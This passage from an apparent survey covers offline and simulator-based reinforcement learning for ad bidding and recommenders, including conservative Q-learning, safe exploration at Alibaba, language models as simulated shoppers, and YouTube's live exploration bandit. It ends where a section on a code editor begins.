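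The policy can hurt the advertiser by bidding high for hours, which spends the budget at a high cost per purchase, or by bidding low, which leaves most of the budget unspent. Mou and colleagues judge safety by the whole day's result because a single odd bid does little damage if the rest of the day goes well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning for Online Advertising in Recommender Systems*, warn that putting an untrained policy straight into a live advertising system damages both revenue and the user's experience.

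### Simulators with and without an auction

*RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018), an early public simulator for advertising, leaves out the auction. Its artificial users alternate between browsing a shop and visiting other websites, where the policy shows them ads. In one example, a user views three products, leaves the shop, ignores an ad for a product they hadn't viewed, then clicks on an ad for one they had and returns to the shop. Rohde and colleagues built the simulator to test policies that differ too much from the one that collected the logs for importance weights to work well.

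Researchers can choose how closely ad clicks in RecoGym follow shopping behaviour and how much repeated ads affect the click rate. If ad clicks follow shopping exactly, a model trained only on shopping records can choose the right ads. The weaker the link, the more important it is to train on records of ad clicks too. But the policy decides only which product to advertise, and there are no budgets or rival bidders, so RecoGym can't be used to learn how much to bid.

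Alibaba's simulator replays the second stage of the auction from the log. For each slot where the advertiser reached that stage, it stores the estimated value and the price, and the policy in training wins if its new score beats the stored price. The simulator leaves out the first stage because reproducing a million bids for every slot would take too much computing. On the real site, a policy that raised its bid would reach some second stages that are missing from the simulator because the advertiser never reached them before. The real first stage might also reject a lower bid that the simulator still lets compete.

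The simulated prices also stay the same whatever the policy does. Real prices depend on everyone's bids, and rivals may have budgets and bidding policies of their own. Suppose a new policy starts winning cheap morning slots that used to go to a rival. The rival has money left in the afternoon and bids more, so afternoon prices rise. Yesterday's log can't show that rise, because the rival had spent that money by the afternoon. To predict it, a simulator would need a model of each rival's budget and how its policy reacts.

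Mou and colleagues compared simulator scores with live A/B test results for ten bidding policies. A policy's simulator score is its reward as a share of the best reward possible with hindsight.

| Policy | Simulator score | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | −2.5% |
| 2 | 0.873 | +3.1% |
| 3 | 0.866 | −3.2% |
| 4 | 0.866 | +1.2% |
| 5 | 0.859 | +4.3% |
| 6 | 0.856 | +4.3% |
| 7 | 0.854 | +4.4% |
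| 8 | 0.843 | −1.5% |
| 9 | 0.843 | +3.6% |
| 10 | 0.811 | +3.8% |

The policy that did best in the simulator ranked ninth live, and the one with the lowest simulator score ranked fourth. The rank correlation is about −0.46, although with only ten policies a negative figure could easily be due to chance. All ten scored above 0.8, so they cover only the top of the range. According to Mou and colleagues, a score below 0.7 indicates a poor policy. The simulator can therefore screen out bad policies but is a poor guide to which of the good ones is best.

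### How a log overrates rare actions

Standard algorithms do badly when they train directly on the logged auctions instead of in a simulator. Mou and colleagues created an artificial auction with 100 advertisers, kept 99 of the bidding policies fixed and trained the last advertiser's policy in three ways. Training in the auction itself gave the highest reward, followed by training in a simulator built from the auction's records and then training on a fixed log.

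The reason lies in how these algorithms estimate value. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. For each logged step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose a policy must choose between two bids. Bid A is worth 1.0, and the log contains 10,000 trials of it, so its estimate is accurate. Bid B is worth only 0.6, because a sale is worth 2.8 and the bid leads to one 3 times in 14, but the old policy tried it just four times. If two of those trials led to sales, B's estimated value is 1.4. An estimate at least that high occurs about one time in five. A new policy trained on this log would then choose B every time and lose 0.4 on each decision. If the log contains many rarely tried bids, at least one will probably be overestimated this much, and the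 policy will favour it, much as an optimiser exploits the errors in a simulator.

The error grows with the number of decisions, because the maximum in the formula carries it back to earlier ones. If each of the day's 96 decisions has its own overrated bid B, and the discount is 1, a day worth at most 96 appears to be worth about 134. For a bid that the old policy never tried, the logs contain no results to correct the neural network's estimate.

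In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call this extrapolation error. They demonstrated it on a simulated hopping robot with three kinds of log: a million varied steps, the log of another agent that was training at the same time, and a million steps by an expert. In every case, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that produced the data. This was true even in the second experiment, where both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the one collecting the data learned well. When trained on the expert's log, the offline learner soon switched from the expert's actions to others whose value it overestimated. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in Atari games, where offline algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

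If the policy in the two-bid example kept choosing B on the real site, the estimate would soon fall towards 0.6, but offline it stays at 1.4 however long training lasts.

### Pessimism and its price

Fujimoto and colleagues address this by restricting the policy to actions like those in the log. Another approach allows any action but lowers the estimated value of actions with little evidence. Suppose the learner subtracts $2/\sqrt{n}$ from an estimate based on $n$ trials. Bid A, with 10,000 trials, drops from 1.0 to 0.98, and bid B, with 4 trials, drops from 1.4 to 0.4, so the policy correctly chooses A.

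Counting trials works in a small example, but real states hardly ever repeat exactly. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, builds the pessimism into training. One common version chooses the estimates $Q$ that minimise

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0} Q(s,a)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(Q(s,a) - y\bigr)^2\right]$$

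The squared term on the right keeps each estimate close to what the logged data support. The logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest estimate in that state, so minimising it lowers the estimates of whichever actions look best. The subtracted average raises the estimates of actions that the behaviour policy $\pi_0$ took. As Levine and colleagues explain, the logged data hold the estimates of familiar actions in place, so the penalty mostly affects unfamiliar ones.

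For the two bids above, a penalty weight $\alpha$ of just 0.01 leaves the estimate for A at 1.00 but lowers the estimate for B from 1.4 to about −1.16. B's new estimate is impossibly low, because at worst the bid sells nothing, but the two bids are now ranked correctly. If the log had 5,000 trials of each bid, the same penalty would change each estimate by at most 0.01.

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. More data reduces the $\alpha$ required. The proof does not guarantee a good policy, because the value of a poor policy can also be underestimated. In their tests on simulated control tasks and games, the final reward was often two to five times that of earlier offline methods.

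Pessimism loses value when the neglected action is better. If bid B is truly worth 1.4, the pessimistic policy still chooses A, loses 0.4 on every decision and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Under the $2/\sqrt{n}$ rule, bid B would overtake A after 23 trials if its average held, and the log contains 4. Running the other 19 on the live site would lose only about 7.6 in total if B turned out to be worth 0.6.

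The penalty can also become too strong when the log contains a lot of bad behaviour. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), conservative Q-learning controlled two simulated robots less well as the share of random actions in its data grew. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (Shu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes excessive caution as a basic problem for offline recommenders. Its method lowers rewards that its user model predicts with little certainty, but also favours variety. On short-video data, the method's reward per test session was 14.1, compared with 2.0 for conservative Q-learning. Much of the gap came from longer sessions (29 steps instead of 9), so favouring variety may have helped as much as reducing caution.

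### Exploring within a limit

Mou and colleagues combine pessimistic training with a small amount of live exploration. They start from the bidding policy already in use, which they consider safe, and allow exploration to reduce the expected result for the day by at most 5%. For some consecutive part of the day, the exploring policy may bid up to $\xi$ above or below the safe bid. For the rest of the day it bids exactly as the safe policy would. The range has to satisfy

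$$\xi \le \frac{\epsilon}{L\, \gamma^{t_1}\, \Delta T}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss, $t_1$ is the step at which exploration starts and $\Delta T$ is the number of steps it lasts. $L$ limits how much the rest of the day's reward can change when a bid changes by one yuan. For example, suppose the safe policy wins 100 purchases a day and the permitted loss is 5. If $L$ is 2, the discount factor is 1 and exploration lasts ten steps, the policy can bid up to $5/(2 \times 10)$, or 0.25 yuan, above or below the safe bid.

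The guarantee depends on the limit $L$. Mou and colleagues prove that $L$ exists if a slightly higher bid never wins many more slots and a slightly smaller budget never makes results much worse for the rest of the day. They argue that any stable advertising system behaves this way, which is plausible most of the time, though a sudden change in rivals' bids could break the assumption. The limit also covers only the expected result of the advertiser whose policy explores, not the harm to rivals who lose slots or pay higher prices.

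Within the permitted range, the policy selects bid $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(a - \mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\hat Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the safe bid and $\hat Q$ comes from the latest round of training. The first term favours bids near the safe one and the second favours bids that look promising. In the live system $\lambda$ was 0.3, so if two bids are equally far from the safe bid and one has an estimate 0.3 higher, the policy tries that one about 2.7 times as often.

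In a live test on 1,300 advertisers, this exploration reduced purchases by 1.83% and raised spending by 0.67%, so each purchase cost about 2.5% more. Random bids around the safe one, without the second term, reduced purchases by 3.32%. Both losses were within the 5% limit. In simulation, even exploration guided by the worst of seven sets of estimates lost 3.52%.

Mou and colleagues used 10,000 advertisers to collect data this way. The advertisers bore the cost, and the paper does not discuss whether they had agreed to it. The checklist attached to the paper has "N/A" for the question about consent from people whose data the researchers used.

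### Training between rounds

After each round of exploration, the system trains a new policy on the collected auctions, using a modified form of conservative Q-learning. Training must still be pessimistic because every exploratory bid stays close to what the original safe policy would bid, so the data contain nothing about bids further away. Mou and colleagues know which policy produced each record, so they don't need to estimate it as YouTube did.

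The same algorithm trained on the same data can produce a good or bad policy, depending on the random numbers it starts from. Engineers would normally test the candidates offline and discard the bad ones, but here the only offline test was the simulator, which ranked good policies poorly. Mou and colleagues therefore designed their modification to make every training run produce similar results.

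The researchers had noticed that estimates of a bid's value usually form a single smooth hump, roughly a quadratic curve, which makes sense because very low bids win little and very high bids waste the budget. They added a penalty that grows as the shape of the new estimates departs from that of the previous round's. In live tests from ten random starting points, the resulting policies beat a simulator-trained policy nine times. The difference in purchases ranged from −0.53% to +3.01% and averaged about 1.3%.

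### How much did the exploration add?

Mou and colleagues trained one policy on ordinary logs from the safe policy and three more after successive rounds of exploration. In live experiments in April and May 2022, the four policies increased purchases by 3.20%, 3.41%, 3.57% and 3.75% compared with the simulator-trained method. The results look like steady improvement, and Mou and colleagues present them that way.

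However, most of the gain came before any exploration. The first policy, which learned only from the safe policy's logs, gained 3.20%. The later rounds together added about half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. In the last test, the two groups made 9,358 and 9,709 purchases, a gain of 3.75%. If purchases were independent, the margin of error on that gain would be about 2.8 percentage points either way, and it would be wider if purchases cluster by advertiser. Direct comparisons between successive policies show gains of 0.65%, 0.47% and 0.95%, all smaller than their margins of error.

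The evidence for training on real auctions instead of in the simulator is stronger. The first policy trained on real auctions led to 42,236 purchases, compared with 40,926 for a policy newly trained in the simulator. That is a gain of 3.2%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. In a separate comparison, it led to 4.1% more purchases than the safe policy already in use, while spending 0.6% less.

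Standard conservative Q-learning led to 40,462 purchases, slightly fewer than the simulator-trained policy, if the matching totals in the paper come from the same test. Pessimism alone was therefore apparently not enough, and the shape penalty seems to explain the improvement.

In an A/B test of bidding policies, advertisers in the two groups may also compete for the same slots, a problem that tests of video recommendations mostly avoid. One group can then gain purchases at the other's expense, and part of the measured gain would disappear if every advertiser adopted the new policy. Mou and colleagues set out to maximise one advertiser's result, so we can't tell from their experiments how much better off advertisers would be as a whole.

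### Models that learn to continue a sequence

Generative bidding models produce bids without estimating a value for each one. One type learns from logged sequences which bid was made in each situation and how much reward followed. The engineer then specifies a high reward, and the model produces the bids that went with such rewards in the logs. *PRO-Bid* (2026) is a generative method designed to respect an advertiser's constraints.

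Such a model can still learn the wrong thing from a log. Suppose 900 logged days had 50 purchases each and 100 days had 80. If an engineer asks for 80, the model copies the bids from the better days. That works if the bids caused the extra sales, but if those days fell in a holiday season, the bids may have had little to do with the increase. If the engineer asks for 200, the model has to extrapolate because no logged day had that many purchases.

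Liu and colleagues use a similar sequence model to choose where to advertise to each user, such as in search results or short videos. The model uses the user's history to predict the next advertising channel in the log and the reward. Training also compares pairs of histories and makes the choices in the one with the higher reward more likely. To stay within budget, the system ranks users by predicted reward and advertises only to those at the top.

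On a public log of 16.5 million advertising events from Criteo, the model predicted the logged channel better than all eleven alternatives. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.50, and the next best was 0.43. Conservative Q-learning and other methods that estimate values did much worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to clicks and purchases being rare. But predicting the logged channel is similar to the next-choice test that Deffayet and colleagues criticise, so the higher score may only mean that the model copied the old policy more closely. Under equal budgets, the model's average reward was about 4% higher than the next best.

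In a 48-hour live test on 1% of Taobao's traffic, revenue per thousand ads shown rose by 0.23%. The test used only the part of the model that summarises a user's history, adding the summaries as an input to the site's existing click predictor. The gain is therefore evidence that the summaries are useful, but the test did not try the channel choices or the budget rule on real shoppers.

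## Language models as simulated users

The simulators at Taobao and YouTube Music each learned user behavior from one platform's records. A large language model is trained on a wide range of text, so researchers can describe a person and a screen to it, ask what the person would do next, and treat the answer as a user's reaction. They can do this even for a product that no customer has seen, and the model can also generate a reason for the choice. In 2026, several groups measured how closely such answers match what real people do.

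### How a language model plays a shopper

Agent4Rec, an early system from 2023, gave each artificial user a profile, a memory and a reflection step. Before each action, it retrieved relevant memories and had the model sum up the interactions so far. Newer simulators follow much the same outline. In *UserArena*, a benchmark based on real shopping sessions, the model receives four things at every step:

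- a real shopper's profile, with lists of recent purchases and clicks;
- the last ten actions in the session and what was on the screen each time;
- a screenshot of the current page, with a text description;
- a list of the actions now possible.

The language model outputs a short reason and one action, such as scrolling, opening a product, adding it to the cart, buying it or leaving. A program then updates the page and prompts the model for the next action.

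Giving a language model a user profile doesn't always make its answers more accurate. In tests for *AlignUSER*, GPT-4.1 predicted 21.5% of users' next actions correctly with a profile and 22.1% without one. Agent4Rec predicted 23.1% correctly.

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, adjusts the model itself to fit recorded sessions. Click records don't include reasons, so *UserArena* used a larger model to write a plausible one for each recorded action. The reasons its simulator learned to give are therefore guesses at why real people acted as they did.

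Ordinary fine-tuning is a form of behaviour cloning, so small errors can accumulate when the model has to continue from its own output. The *UserArena* team therefore added a stage in which the model writes its own response and a fixed copy of it, the teacher, supplies better probabilities for each word. The teacher also gets a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session. The model in training doesn't, and it shouldn't learn to imitate predictions that depend on information it will never have. If $q^0$ is the teacher's prediction without the summary and $q^I$ its prediction with it, the target is a mixture

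$$q^{\lambda} \propto (q^0)^{1-\lambda}\,(q^I)^{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ as large as possible, up to 1, while the KL divergence of $q^\lambda$ from $q^0$ stays within 0.02. Suppose the next word decides between clicking and leaving, and the summary raises the teacher's probability of a click from 50% to 80%. The limit then sets the target at about 60%.

### SimRec: training a recommender on a simulated shopper

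Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SimRec*, used a language-model shopper to train a recommender that is itself a small language model, with 4 billion parameters. The recommender can search a catalogue, read a product's details, look up a summary of the shopper's past preferences, ask a question or recommend a product. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, plays the shopper. Training works as follows:

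1. The recommender gets a shopping request from a public dataset. The simulated shopper gets a description of the need behind it. Neither gets the list of products that count as correct.
2. The recommender uses its tools in any order. Each search returns 100 products, of which it can read the top 20.
3. When it recommends a product, a program checks the product against the list. If it isn't there, the simulated shopper explains what the product lacks, and the dialogue continues.
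4. The dialogue ends with a correct product or when it reaches a limit on recommendations or turns. The system then computes a reward.
5. The recommender attempts each task eight times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

The recommender earns 1 point for a correct final recommendation and up to 1 more for how high its best search ranked a correct product. If only one product is correct and it ranks $k$th in that search, the second part is $1/\log_2(k+1)$, so third place earns 0.5. The recommender also gets small bonuses for using each tool and small penalties for repeated searches and long dialogues.

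For an attempt with reward $R_i$, the strength of the update depends on how it compares with the other attempts at the same task:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose one attempt finds the product in third place and recommends it, three find it there but recommend something else, and four never find it. Ignoring the small adjustments, the rewards are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 across the eight attempts. The successful attempt gets a score of about 2.3, the near misses 0.3 and the failures −0.8. The near misses are still slightly reinforced, which matters because correct recommendations are rare.

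In a large catalogue, many searches miss the right product. After two turns by the simulated shopper, the system may therefore insert a correct product at a random position among the 20 products the recommender can read. This gives the recommender practice in choosing between products. The search part of the reward ignores the inserted product, and the system never inserts one in tests.

The program rewards the recommender only for products on the list, so an overly agreeable simulated shopper can't get a bad product rewarded, though it can still give unhelpful advice. However, a product outside the list counts as a failure even if a real shopper would have been happy with it.

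On a set of 901 Amazon shopping searches, training raised the share of correct final recommendations from 21.2% to 24.1%, or 26 more correct products. On a second dataset with more complex requests, the share rose from 8.3% to 9.8%. When the first recommendation was wrong, the trained recommender eventually found a correct product 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the untrained one. It also read product details three times as often. However, Kimi K2.6, a much larger model with no such training, was correct on 40.4% of the first set. Training had a larger effect on search quality, where the small model scored slightly higher than the larger ones.

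Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model that plays the shopper and kept everything else the same:

| Model playing the shopper | Search quality (out of 100) | Correct final recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.4 | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.4 | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.9 | 26.4% |

Search quality fell by 1.0 point with one replacement simulator and rose by 1.5 points with the other. The share of correct recommendations varied by 4.0 percentage points between simulators, more than the 2.9 points gained from training. With 901 searches, some of this variation could be chance. It is unclear whether the team trained a new recommender with each simulator or only tested the existing one. Either way, a gain measured with one simulator could partly depend on that simulator, and the table can't show which of the three behaves most like a real shopper.

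### Customers who find it hard to say no

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tests simulated customers against real decisions, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. Selling by chat differs from recommending items in a feed, but these customers were deciding whether to spend their own money. Many other tests compare simulators with paid participants who have been told what to want.

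At three points in each conversation, Chen gave a language model the parent's profile and the real exchange so far, and asked it to write the parent's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages as 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) or 4 (deciding to buy). In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", rated 0, while the simulated parent asked "How much?", rated 3.

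Across 374 conversations, simulated messages were on average 0.09 stages too high for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones showed a parent considering the offer. The simulator thus made parents who were losing interest appear to be considering the offer. It didn't invent purchases, since the share of messages in the final, deciding stage was 4.3% in both sets. Results were similar with a simulator from a different company, and with a different model rating the messages.

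Chen suggests that the cause is chat model training, which rewards helpful, engaged replies and includes few examples of people who give curt answers or stop answering.

Telling the model that it may be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced the error for non-buyers to 0.10 stages, but messages for buyers became 0.19 stages too low. The difference between the groups hardly shrank, so Chen concludes that the instruction only moves the error from one group to the other.

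That conclusion may be too harsh, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. Suppose two parents have the same profile and the same conversation so far, but one is about to give up (stage 0) and the other is about to ask the price (stage 3). The model's input is the same for both, so at best it gives each reply half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. That average is 1.5 stages too high for the first parent and 1.5 too low for the second, even though the model reproduces the mix of replies exactly.

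The average over all customers is a fairer test. If 28% of them buy, as in the full set of conversations, Chen's figures imply an average error of about 0.31 stages with the ordinary prompt and 0.02 with the added instruction. The instruction may fix more of the error than Chen says, at least for the average message. But a simulator that is right on average can still react wrongly to particular sales tactics.

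Chen tested sales tactics with the ordinary prompt. After a neutral question from the sales agent, real and simulated parents considered the offer about equally often (3.5% and 4.7%). After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones considered it. When the agent pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real parents and 10.7% of simulated ones resisted.

A policy trained on these simulated parents would learn to pitch too much. Suppose its reward is the share of parents who consider the offer, and a gentler approach achieves 60% with both real and simulated parents. The gentler approach beats the pitch by 15 percentage points with real parents but loses to it by 15 points in the simulator, so the policy learns to pitch. A reward for completed purchases might reduce the problem, but Chen measured only the next message, so we don't know how many of the extra simulated parents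 who consider the offer would buy in a longer simulation.

### Accepting what doesn't fit

Other simulated users also agree too readily. *CustomerSim* (2026) describes simulated shoppers that accepted products with features their profiles ruled out. Training the simulator with reinforcement learning made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in simulators that describe a user's tastes and activity level separately. The activity level should affect only how long the user browses, but raising it also made the simulated users interact with items that didn't match their tastes, apparently to keep the session going. Their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed, so a recommender could look better just because its test users were more active. Kim and colleagues reduced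 the problem by having the model judge every page against a standard based on the user's preferences.

Such errors can inflate a recommender's score and also lead it to recommend the wrong products. Suppose that out of 100 real shoppers, 10 would buy a well-matched product and 2 a poorly matched one, while out of 100 simulated shoppers, 12 would buy the good match and 8 the poor one. If the good match earns 1 yuan per sale and the poor match 2 yuan, the good match brings in 12 yuan in the simulator and the poor match 16. A policy trained there to maximize profit would recommend the poor match and earn 4 yuan from the real shoppers instead of 10.

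### From one action to a whole session

*UserArena* compares simulated and real shoppers at five levels, using 64,729 sessions from 11,010 people. The lowest level checks only that the model's output is an action the page allows. The next tests whether the model predicts what a real shopper did from the same screen. At the other three levels, the simulator runs whole sessions by itself, and the tests compare how sessions unfold, how different groups of shoppers behave, and overall results such as click rates.

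The table gives one measure from each level for single sessions. Both simulators use the same 2-billion-parameter model, but only the second was fine-tuned.

| Measure | Agent4Rec | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Valid actions in free-running sessions | 82% | 97% |
| Next action exactly right | 12% | 32% |
| Error in average session length | 6.1 actions | 1.7 actions |
| Similarity within groups of shoppers (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
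| Error in clicks per action on the feed | 0.47 | 0.003 |

Agent4Rec's last figure, an error of 0.47, almost certainly means that its simulated users click far too often. Real shoppers scroll down the feed about three times for every product they open, so their click rate is too low for the simulated rate to be 0.47 below it. The small model may be part of the cause, and Agent4Rec could do better with a larger one.

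The fine-tuned simulator got most individual actions wrong, by a score that leaves out scrolling and weights the other action types equally, but its overall click rate was almost right. For comparing recommenders, an accurate click rate is more useful than accurate individual actions, provided the rate also changes correctly when the recommendations change. A simulator could match the average by clicking on every fifth product, regardless of what the recommender showed.

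The benchmark compares simulated users' response to a change in ranking with that of real shoppers in a past A/B test. The fine-tuned simulator came closest, reproducing 71% of the real difference in click rate, while the same model without tuning reproduced almost none of it. Two more capable general models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, were more sensitive to the change than real shoppers, producing 158% and 215% of the real difference. The test covered only one pair of policies, so it can't show whether these errors are typical.

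### How much of the range is missing

A simulator can also be realistic in each conversation but imitate too few kinds of people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators for this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the original users' goals with a new assistant. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real users in each cluster with the share of simulated users.

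Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the shares are identical. If real users divide equally between two kinds of behaviour and a simulator produces only one of them, the divergence is about 0.22, using natural logarithms. On coding, the best simulator scored 0.246, while two matched groups of real users differed by only 0.028. On writing, the best general model scored 0.466, and the real groups differed by 0.020.

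Simulators came closest to real users in what they asked for and the background they gave, and differed most in style and conversational moves. Larger models weren't reliably closer to real users. In a preliminary experiment, a model without the usual chat training came closer than the version with it, which fits Chen's explanation for the missing refusals. Mixing simulators with different habits also made them more like real users. A recommender trained on a narrow simulated population could learn to serve the users that the language model imitates easily, without training on any others.

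### The case for using them

Supporters can accept most of these faults and still argue that simulated users are worth having. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* points out that live A/B tests are slow and expensive and can give real people a worse experience. SimRec's training logs contain 31,808 dialogues, many with bad recommendations that no real shopper received.

Language models may also help with new products. In the *UserArena* data, 92% of the products that people clicked on received only one click. A conventional model can learn very little from one click, but a language model can use the product's title, description and picture to predict how people will respond to it. The overall scores don't show how accurate these predictions are for new products.

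The evidence is stronger for having simulated users give reasons. From a reward of zero alone, a recommender can't distinguish a book in the wrong genre from one the reader already owned. In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user rate and review each suggested product, based on the real user's past reviews and other people's reviews of the product. The recommender then used the simulated review to make a second suggestion. In one example, it suggested *Twilight* to a fantasy reader. The simulated reader asked for less romance and more adventure, and the recommender then suggested *The Lightning Thief*.

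Both suggestions were scored by whether they matched the next product in the real user's history, so, as in SimRec, the simulated user didn't decide the reward. On phone accessories, the correct product was among the first ten recommendations 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a method that started from the same model but learned without reviews. Simple "I like it" or "I do not like it" comments made almost no difference. Swapping in another user's review of the same product gave worse results than using no reviews, so the benefit came from comments that suited the particular user. But these were all offline tests of predicting the next item, which can reward a recommender for copying past behaviour.

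Fine-tuning on real behaviour is the best way to improve the fidelity of simulated users. It accounted for much of the improvement in *UserArena*, and in the study by Mehri and colleagues a fine-tuned simulator with 8 billion parameters matched the best general models on coding. However, fine-tuning requires plenty of real sessions, so it is less useful where data are scarce. The simulator also inherits the selection bias in those sessions, as older simulators do.

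### No live result so far

No platform appears to have published results from a live A/B test of a recommender trained on users simulated by a language model. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work, and *UserArena* used an A/B test to check simulators, not to test a policy trained in one. Taobao's gains with live users came from training in an older kind of simulator, built from records of random rankings.

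The closest evidence comes from chat assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same assistant with reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. Then 283 people talked to the trained assistants and chose between them.

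People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The training therefore had no measurable benefit for them, although it had raised the assistant's reward in conversations with the role-playing model. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time, each with a margin of 3.8 points.

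In automated tests, larger fine-tuned models produced better assistants, but larger role-playing models did not. The experiment shows that training on simulated users can produce an assistant real people prefer, if the simulator has learned from real people. A recommender would be tested differently, because its users seldom compare two versions side by side. They click, buy or leave, and Chen's simulated customers were worst at leaving.

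## Systems that do learn from live users

A few companies train on the reactions of real users instead of simulated ones. Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* that companies still seldom deploy an agent that keeps learning, rather than a fixed policy, because they consider it unsafe. YouTube and the code editor Cursor have both trained on live users on a large scale.

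### New videos on YouTube

YouTube's REINFORCE recommender learned from logs up to a day old, which contained little data on newly uploaded videos. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a contextual bandit that YouTube added to find good videos among those uploaded in the last few days.

Before any exploration, filters remove videos that fail safety rules or minimum quality standards. A model trained on logs then places users and videos in a common space, with users close to videos they are likely to enjoy. The system divides users into 15,000 clusters (30,000 in a larger version) and links each cluster only to the nearest videos. The bandit explores only these linked pairs. With a million videos and 30,000 clusters there would be 30 billion possible pairs, and the larger version keeps about 20 million of them, or one in 1,500.

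The live cycle works like this:

1. On 1% or 2% of traffic, the bandit picks a new video and shows it at a fixed position on the page, bypassing the usual ranking model.
2. The system combines several signs of satisfaction with the video into a reward.
3. It updates its estimates for that video in the viewer's clusters and sends them to the machines that choose the next videos. Half of all reactions complete this trip within 45 minutes, and 95% within 74.
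4. On the other 98% or 99% of traffic, a second copy of the bandit stops exploring. It passes the videos with the best estimates to the ranking model, where they compete with candidates from other sources.

YouTube reshuffles the exploration traffic frequently, so the same people don't receive the experimental videos all the time.

The algorithm is a cheaper version of LinUCB, which Yahoo used for news. Yahoo described each visitor with six numbers, but here each visitor has a weight for every cluster. LinUCB would need a table of 15,000 by 15,000 numbers for each video. Yi and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the table. If $w_c$ is the viewer's weight for cluster $c$, video $j$ gets the score

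$$\sum_c w_c\,\frac{b_{j,c}}{d_{j,c}} + \alpha\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{w_c^2}{d_{j,c}}}$$

where the sums cover the ten or so clusters closest to the viewer. After a reward $r$, the system adds $w_c^2$ to $d_{j,c}$ and $w_c r$ to $b_{j,c}$. The first term estimates the reward and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. If everyone belonged to a single cluster with a weight of 1, the bonus would be about $\alpha/10$ after 100 showings and $\alpha/100$ after 10,000. A video that nobody has seen gets an infinite bonus, so it goes to the front of the queue.

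The shortcut lets the system process millions of updates per second, but it counts overlapping evidence more than once. Suppose every viewer belongs equally to two clusters, with a weight of 0.5 in each, and a video always earns a reward of 1. After 100 showings, $b$ is 50 and $d$ is about 25 in both clusters, so the estimated reward is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2$, or 2. Doubling every estimate would leave the order of the videos unchanged, but an equally good video linked to only one of the clusters would get an estimate of 1 and rank lower.

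Yi and colleagues tested how much speed matters by delaying the updates. An extra 20 minutes reduced the total reward from explored videos by 11.8%, and an extra 40 minutes by 22.8%, because the bandit kept showing poor videos after viewers had rejected them. Even with the normal delay, the bandit could show one video far too often before the first reactions arrived, so it picks at random from the five highest-scoring videos.

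In a week-long A/B test, the larger version raised satisfied engagement by 0.15% on the traffic that didn't explore, and engagement with new videos by 8.33%. Engagement fell by 0.19% on the 2% of traffic that did explore. Weighted by traffic, the gain was nearly 40 times the loss. A comparison over several weeks also found 0.04% more daily active users. The effects are small, and the published table has no margins of error, but YouTube can evidently tolerate showing a bad video to 2% of traffic for an hour.

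A second experiment tested exploration of a pool of about ten million videos. Yi and colleagues divided both the users and the videos, giving each group its own tenth of the pool to explore, so that one group's discoveries could not spread to the other. Many more videos reached an audience, and engagement fell by only 0.05%.

The bandit treats every recommendation as a separate problem. It learns quickly which new videos people like, but it doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations over an evening. It wasn't trained to increase daily users, so their rise was a by-product.

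### A code editor that retrains every two hours

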